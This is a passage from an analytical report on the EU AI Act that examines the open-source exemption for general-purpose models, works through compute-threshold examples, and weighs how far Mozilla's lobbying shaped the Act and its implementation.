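Read literally, the recital would exclude a project that sold any support for its model. The European Commission is more lenient in its guidelines, which allow paid support, premium versions and extra tools if they are optional and the model remains free to use. A developer loses the exemption if it charges businesses for a model that academics can use for free, makes customers buy support to get access, or offers the model only on its own website with paid advertising.

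The recital lets developers use personal data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, but the guidelines allow this only for security. A project could verify the identity of people who download its model, but it would risk losing the exemption if it required their email addresses for marketing.

The Commission considers how a developer earns money rather than how much, which is not the revenue test Mozilla wanted. The guidelines do give the clarity Mozilla asked for, with examples of what does and does not qualify for the exemption. The Commission decides case by case who counts as a provider and when a model is on the market. But neither the recitals nor the guidelines are binding, so a developer could argue in court that Article 53(2) contains no monetisation test.

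### A small volunteer model

Suppose volunteers train a language model with 8 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens and upload it to a public repository under a licence that allows any use. At six operations per parameter per token, the training takes about 1.4 × 10^23 operations. The Commission's test for a GPAI model includes a threshold of 10^23 operations, so this model would probably be one. A model half the size, trained on the same text, would fall below the threshold and probably have no GPAI duties.

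The volunteers might still have no obligations, because the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free of charge. The coalition wanted a clear rule that uploading to a repository doesn't count. The European Commission instead lists a first upload as an example of placing a model on the market, subject to case-by-case assessment. If a group has no formal organisation, its coordinator will usually be the provider, so one volunteer could be responsible for the whole project's compliance.

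If the Act does apply, the volunteers qualify for the exemption as long as they publish the required information and don't monetise the model. They would then need only to provide the copyright policy and the training summary, and to cooperate with the authorities on request. This largely meets Mozilla's request for proportionate duties. They could sell optional support without losing the exemption, but they would lose it if they sold businesses a separate licence.

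### A very large model with a restrictive licence

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights under a licence that requires firms with monthly users above a set number to ask for permission. The training takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

The user limit in the company's licence and the size of its model each rule out the exemption, so removing the limit alone would make no difference. The company must meet all the duties in Article 53(1) and the extra safety duties in Article 55. This satisfies Mozilla's request for safeguards, since the company can't avoid scrutiny by calling its model "open".

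If the same company released a model as small as the volunteers', however, it would get the same exemption as they do, provided the licence was unrestricted, with no user limit, and the company did not monetise the model. Mozilla had wanted duties to reflect what open-source communities can manage, and the coalition wanted them to reflect the developer's position in the industry. Article 53(2) does neither, because it does not consider the developer's resources.

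### Too strict for small projects, or too generous to large firms

Kazeeva objects that the monetisation test conflicts with the usual meaning of open source. In the free software movement, "free" refers to freedom, not price, and the OSI allows developers to sell open-source software. The test is especially hard on projects with modest income. A three-person team that charges a hospital a small licence fee loses the exemption just as a multinational would, and the microenterprise exception doesn't help because the hospital isn't a microenterprise.

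The counterargument is that a developer who charges for a product can reasonably be expected to document it. This is a good reason to require information for customers, but a weaker reason to make a tiny team keep a full technical file for regulators. However, Kazeeva also argues that the OSI's AI definition would require developers to publish nearly all the information covered by the exemption. If so, a fully open project would have little extra work when it starts charging, while a developer that publishes little besides its weights would have much more.

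Others worry about large firms. Kazeeva calls the exemption a major loophole for developers outside the EU, because they don't need an authorised representative. This makes them harder for the authorities to reach, but it doesn't give them a cost advantage over European developers, who never had to appoint a representative. In September 2023, Meta wanted the exemption extended to "similarly permissive licences", which might have let a company write its own restrictions and still qualify. Legislators did not adopt the idea.

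The systemic-risk limit is the main response to these concerns, but it depends heavily on training compute. As small models become more capable, large companies will therefore be able to release more powerful models without losing the exemption.

The exemption also conflicts with Mozilla's own position on the value chain. A firm that builds a hiring tool on an exempt model has no right under Article 53 to the information that other developers must supply. Mozilla answered that the firm could examine an open model itself. The firm can test the model, since the weights are public, and the European Commission expects developers to publish the model's capabilities and limitations. But an exempt developer can keep the training data secret apart from the summary, so the firm may be unable to check it.

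### Mozilla's own interest

Mozilla develops open-source AI and has a commercial interest in the rules. Its 2023 paper mentioned Mozilla.ai, its company for open-source AI tools, but did not discuss how an exemption would affect that business. Its stake has since grown. *Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai* describes a new AI agent platform for professionals and non-technical teams. The Logic (2026) reported that Mozilla's venture arm had invested in two AI start-ups, and Mozilla now measures its progress on AI against "both mission and money".

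On 16 September 2026 Mozilla (2026) announced a partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer. Mozilla is adding the Mistral Small 4 model to the test version of Smart Window, an AI assistant in Firefox, in the United States and Canada, and opening the test to users in France. Users can still choose other models. Mozilla presented the partnership as an open-source alternative to browsers tied to large technology companies. According to eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps*, Firefox also uses a Mistral Small model on Mozilla's servers to summarise pages on some mobile devices.

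Mozilla's direct benefit from the exemption is probably small. Any relief under Article 53(2) would go to Mistral as the provider of its own models. Article 2(12) would not free Mozilla from the transparency duties for Smart Window, because an assistant that people talk to falls under Article 50. The indirect benefit is larger, because lighter rules for open models may give Mozilla more of them to choose from and make it less dependent on the largest AI companies.

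The partnership came three years after the openness paper, so it can't explain what Mozilla asked for then. Most of those requests would also have made the exemption narrower than the one legislators adopted. A company that only wanted a good supply of cheap models would hardly have suggested that developers publish their training data. The revenue criterion, however, could have let a small company such as Mozilla.ai charge for open models and keep the exemption. That would have depended partly on whose revenue counted, since the Mozilla group as a whole earned far more than the 10 to 20 million Mozilla had mentioned.

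## How far Mozilla influenced the law and its implementation

Several of Mozilla's requests resemble provisions in the adopted Act. That alone doesn't show that Mozilla caused them, because well over a hundred other organisations commented on the same drafts and often wanted the same changes.

### What would count as evidence

The simplest check is whether Mozilla requested a change before it appeared in a draft. If many others made the same request, Mozilla's own influence is harder to establish. The best evidence would connect Mozilla to the people who wrote the text, such as a dated meeting shortly before a change, an amendment that copies Mozilla's wording, or a negotiator who says where an idea came from.

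Some large companies left evidence of this kind. Corporate Europe Observatory describes a 134-page document that Meta sent to national governments during the trilogue. It set out the three institutions' versions of the Act side by side and added Meta's preferred wording for dozens of articles, so a reader could compare that wording with the final text line by line. The group also obtained a Microsoft position paper, dated 13 October 2023, that responded to a plan for regulating foundation models in tiers. The plan became public only on 17 October, so Microsoft evidently had inside information. Even these papers prove only that the companies had access and tried to influence the Act, not that they succeeded. Mozilla's nearest equivalent is its August 2023 letter to Parliament's negotiators.

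### The public database

The Commission's 2021 proposal already included a public database of high-risk AI systems. Mozilla welcomed the database the same day and said that much would depend on what information it contained. Under the proposal, only providers had to register, so the public could have looked up a hiring tool but not the employers using it.

In its April 2022 position, the Mozilla Foundation asked that all deployers of high-risk systems register in the database and explain the purpose and context of their use. It also wanted developers to add information on each system's design, general logic, performance and foreseeable risks, and the database to include serious incidents and malfunctions.

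Others had asked for much of this earlier. In August 2021, *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the digital rights group Access Now, proposed that the database cover deployers, which the drafts called "users". That November, 114 civil society organisations, not including Mozilla, made the same request in *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). They wanted an entry for every deployment, naming the deployer, the purpose and the people affected.

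Parliament's lead negotiators, Benifei and Tudorache, took up part of the idea in their draft report of 20 April 2022, which would have required public authorities to register. The European Parliament (2022) explained that people in democratic societies expect more transparency from public authorities than from other users. Mozilla's position commented on this draft, so it can't have prompted it, although Mozilla may have spoken to the negotiators beforehand. Mozilla also wanted private deployers to register, but Parliament's final position made that voluntary. In July 2023, a coalition still asked for compulsory registration in its *Civil society AI Act trilogues statement* (2023), but didn't get it.

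Article 49 of the adopted Act requires public authorities, and those acting for them, to register their use of most high-risk systems in the database that the Commission maintains under Article 71. A city council that screens job applicants with an AI tool must therefore register, but a supermarket chain using the same tool need not. Under another article, the chain must still tell applicants when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but a journalist couldn't use the database to find out which companies use the tool. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

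Mozilla's other two requests had mixed results. Providers must now give a concise description of a system's operating logic and the data it uses, which the 2021 proposal did not require. The database does not include serious incidents, which providers report to the authorities instead.

Similar wording can also mislead about where an amendment came from, as the requests about a system's logic show. Mozilla asked for descriptions of "design, general logic, and performance", and the 2021 coalition had asked for "general logic, key design and optimisation choices". The coalition took its phrase from the Commission's list of technical documentation, so neither group needed to copy the other. An amendment using the same words could have come from Mozilla, the coalition or the original proposal.

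### The right to complain

The Commission's proposal gave people affected by an AI system no way to complain under the Act. The 2021 coalition wanted public interest organisations to be able to lodge complaints that would trigger an investigation. On 31 March 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, called for the Act to allow individual complaints and collective action, as Computer Weekly reported. Three weeks later, Benifei and Tudorache included a complaint mechanism in their draft.

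Mozilla again supported a provision already in the draft. It proposed clarifying that consumer groups, labour unions and similar bodies should be able to complain on behalf of others, and pointed to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as a model.

Article 85 allows any natural or legal person to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, if they have grounds to believe somebody has broken it. Since a union or a consumer group is a legal person, this covers much of what Mozilla wanted. A union could report a faulty hiring tool without finding a rejected applicant willing to come forward.

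However, the right to complain under Article 85 is weaker than the GDPR right it was modelled on. Under the GDPR, an authority must tell complainants the outcome of their complaint, and complainants can go to court if it does nothing. Article 85 only requires the authority to take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. Parliament's 2023 text included a right to challenge the authority in court, but negotiators dropped it in the trilogue.

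### What Mozilla claimed in June 2023

On the day Parliament adopted its position, the Mozilla Foundation (2023) listed improvements it had "actively pushed for": more accountability along the value chain, more transparency, and new rights for individuals. The statement's more detailed list included duties for foundation model developers, registration by public-sector deployers, and a way for affected people to complain.

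This claim is careful and probably true. Mozilla had publicly asked for all of these things, and it did not say that Parliament acted because of its requests. Other groups described the process similarly. EDRi's *Civil society reacts to European Parliament AI Act draft Report* (2022) compared the April 2022 draft with the nine recommendations in the coalition's statement, which by then had 123 signatories. ICCL, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, went further, with a headline announcing that Parliament had embraced its recommendations. It also praised registration by public authorities and wanted to extend it to all users. All of these groups may have contributed, but this evidence does not show that any one of them was solely responsible.

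Some of Mozilla's requests failed. In 2022 Mozilla, like the coalition, wanted the Commission to be able to add entirely new areas to the list of high-risk uses. The adopted Act lets the Commission add uses only within the eight existing areas, so adding a new area requires a change in the law.

In its June 2023 statement, Mozilla also criticised Parliament for weakening the classification of high-risk systems. Parliament's text let a company avoid the requirements by notifying the authorities that its system posed no significant risk. During the trilogue, the Commission suggested a filter under which companies would assess the risk themselves. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a hundred civil society organisations objected and Parliament's legal service criticised the idea, but the negotiators agreed on it in principle in late October. The adopted Act includes such a filter.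 Mozilla's objection was unlikely to prevent this when criticism from Parliament's own lawyers had not.

### Access to the negotiators

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their personal staff. Members of Parliament declared 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with industry and about one in ten with civil society.

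Parliament had its most meetings, 67, in March 2023, when the lead negotiators proposed rules for general-purpose AI. The American Chamber of Commerce, which represents US technology companies in Brussels, had seven meetings that month. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

These figures show who got meetings. They are less useful for showing who got their way, because three months after the peak Parliament voted for duties on foundation models that the companies disliked. The counts are also incomplete. The researchers identified AI meetings in Parliament by searching for terms in their titles, which would miss a meeting listed only as "digital policy". The Commission's public records cover only commissioners, their staff and the heads of departments, according to a note in LobbyFacts' *Avaaz Foundation*. They leave out lower-ranking officials, who do much of the drafting.

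The published counts don't list Mozilla separately, and it isn't clear whether it would count as industry or civil society. Its known meetings with MEPs took place too late to have influenced the 2024 Act. One is the meeting with Michael McNamara in April 2026 on the Digital Omnibus. MP of the Week's *Laura BALLARÍN CEREZA*, a page on a Spanish MEP, lists another on or after 29 April 2026. That meeting may have had little to do with AI, because Ballarín Cereza's other meetings that spring were mostly about protecting children online and the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law on which Mozilla had made recommendations.

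Axel Voss, a German conservative who followed the AI omnibus for the largest group in Parliament, declared meetings with OpenAI and Mistral but none with Mozilla between late October 2024 and November 2025, according to MP of the Week's *Axel VOSS* (2026). But he took on the omnibus only in February 2026 and had no declared meetings after November 2025, so the list does not cover that negotiation.

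Missing records are weak evidence that no meeting took place. Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* found that many MEPs with no published meetings had probably held some without declaring them. Before a reform in late 2023, most MEPs did not have to publish their meetings. For the Commission, a better source may be the papers its digital department released in response to a request titled "Meetings on the AI Act". The request appears on *Bram Vranken*, a user's page on a site for EU document requests.

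Mozilla also relied on methods that leave few records. In a 2022 ZDNet interview, *The EU AI Act could help get to Trustworthy AI*, Gahntz said the task was to sway public opinion, MEPs, national officials and Commission staff. Surman spoke of making allies and debating in public. Mozilla's debate that November with Kim van Sparrentak, an MEP working on the Act, fits this approach and is at least a contact with a known date. An MEP could adopt an argument from such an event without leaving any record of where it came from.

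### Other explanations for the rules on models

Mozilla and Parliament were both addressing general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Gahntz had used GPT-3 to argue for duties on developers seven months earlier, and members of Parliament had been debating the subject since the summer. But the release made it a political priority. By March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache were proposing to treat systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities, and Parliament shifted to a separate set of duties for foundation models.

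In April 2023, twelve MEPs working on the Act, including both lead negotiators, published an open letter committing to rules tailored to foundation models. They were responding to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The expert brief that Gahntz helped to lead came out that month. It may have strengthened the negotiators' case for broad rules, but they had already started work on the subject in March.

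The strongest argument that Mozilla influenced the law is probably that it was prepared. When legislators suddenly needed rules for general-purpose AI, they could use Mozilla's worked example, proposed division of duties and list of loopholes. These would have been useful to a parliamentary office with few technical staff. The argument is weaker because Google and Microsoft had also prepared, and they had many more meetings.

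Even the provisions that more closely match Mozilla's proposals may have come from other sources. Mozilla wanted the law to take computing power into account, and Article 51 does. But a US executive order issued in October 2023, during the trilogue, also used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Jordan Maris and the open-source exemption

Jordan Maris, who later joined the Open Source Initiative (OSI), wrote that "I was responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI" in the Act while working for the EU. The comment appeared in a forum discussion of the OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*.

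Maris claims direct involvement, which is stronger evidence than a similarity between a position paper and an article of the Act. But this is one person's account, and it includes no dates or drafts. Maris also doesn't specify whether the comment refers to the Act's open-source exemption for systems or the one for models. Others in Parliament, the Council and the Commission had to agree to each exemption.

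Maris's account makes it harder to credit Mozilla with the idea of an exemption, though Mozilla may have contributed, since Maris doesn't say whose arguments were persuasive. Mozilla published its openness paper during the trilogue, after Parliament had adopted an exemption, and used it to ask for a clearer definition and safeguards. If Mozilla influenced this part of the law, it more likely affected those details than the decision to have an exemption.

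### The Code of Practice

After the Act became law, the rules for GPAI models still needed detail, and the voluntary Code of Practice supplied some of it. The evidence of influence is better for the drafting of the code, but it concerns the OSI rather than Mozilla.

Early drafts required developers to adopt acceptable use policies and to prohibit certain uses of their models. An open-source licence cannot forbid uses, so open-source developers could not have complied. *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, published by the Open Source Initiative, says that the Initiative raised the problem after the first draft and saw no improvement in the second. The Initiative and like-minded organisations then wrote to the chairs of the drafting process. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, made the policies optional and exempted open-source AI from the requirement to prohibit certain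 uses.

The OSI's account of its influence is plausible, because the change followed a specific objection, a second draft without the change, and a letter. But the OSI is describing its own success, and the letter may not have been decisive. Maris wrote on the forum that an exemption for open-source systems would have satisfied the OSI, yet the change made the policies optional for every GPAI developer. Another participant pointed out that this would please the makers of large closed models. Since the change went further than the OSI needed, others may well have lobbied for it too.

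Mozilla's part in this is unconfirmed, because the OSI doesn't name the organisations that joined its letter.

### The training-data template and the developer guide

The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, a phrase that leaves a great deal open. In late July 2025 the Commission published a template for the summary. Mozilla said the template partly mirrored recommendations based on its work with Open Future over the previous year, but fell short of expectations in many respects.

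This is Mozilla's most specific claim about implementation. The claim is supported by the timing, because Mozilla's work came before the template. The subject was also narrow, and Mozilla had a partner that specialised in it. Mozilla's criticism of the template makes the claim more credible too, since an organisation inflating its role would have less reason to complain about the result. But "mirror" describes a similarity, which doesn't establish that Mozilla influenced the template. Copyright holders, researchers and AI companies also had a strong interest in it, and some of its features may have been obvious choices. Comparing the template with all the submissions would show which features only Mozilla and Open Future had suggested.

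Mozilla, the AI model host Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, published a guide for open-source developers in August 2025 to mark the Act's first anniversary. The guide explains what a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is, which duties apply and who qualifies for an exemption, and includes an interactive flowchart to help developers work through these questions. It draws on the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines.

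The guide didn't change any rules, since the Commission had already published them, but it could affect how the law works in practice by helping developers avoid mistakes. Without it, a volunteer might withdraw a small model in the mistaken belief that it carries heavy duties, or unknowingly lose the exemption by overlooking the monetisation test. The number of developers who have used the guide is unconfirmed.

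Mozilla has made a bolder claim about the EU's rules on digital identity, which could have forced browsers to trust website certificates chosen by governments. *Behind the Manifesto*, its review of its policy work in 2025, says that Mozilla "helped secure clear legal safeguards" in those rules. Mozilla decides which certificates its Firefox browser trusts, so it had expertise that few others in Brussels could offer. The review makes no similar claim about the AI Act, where Mozilla's position was less unusual. Since the review covers only 2025, this omission is not evidence about the negotiations of 2021 to 2023.

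### The AI omnibus

The omnibus moved the law towards some of Mozilla's requests and away from others. It made the Article 25 duties to help downstream firms more specific and backed adequate resources for the AI Office, but it also postponed the high-risk rules for listed areas to December 2027.

The delay affects both the database and the right to complain. Until the high-risk classification applies, the city council in the earlier example has no legal duty to register its hiring tool, and a rejected applicant can't base a complaint on the high-risk requirements. People can still complain about breaches of other parts of the Act, such as its ban on most uses of emotion recognition at work.

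Mozilla's position on these changes is unclear. In August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed the omnibus, Mozilla noted calls to "stop the clock" on the Act and said it would keep working to make implementation a success. It argued that good regulation and innovation complement each other. This suggests scepticism about a delay, but Mozilla did not explicitly reject one. In its review of 2025, it mentioned the EU's efforts to streamline its AI rules but did not take a side.

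Mozilla has also joined Mistral, Hugging Face and others in urging European lawmakers to make openness central to the EU's digital strategy, according to MLex's *Mozilla, Mistral AI, others say openness should be core*. Supporters and opponents of the omnibus could both share that broad aim. Without a stated position from Mozilla on the delay or the new wording of Article 25, neither change can be counted as a win or a loss for its lobbying on the omnibus, even where the change helps or hurts something Mozilla asked for in 2022.
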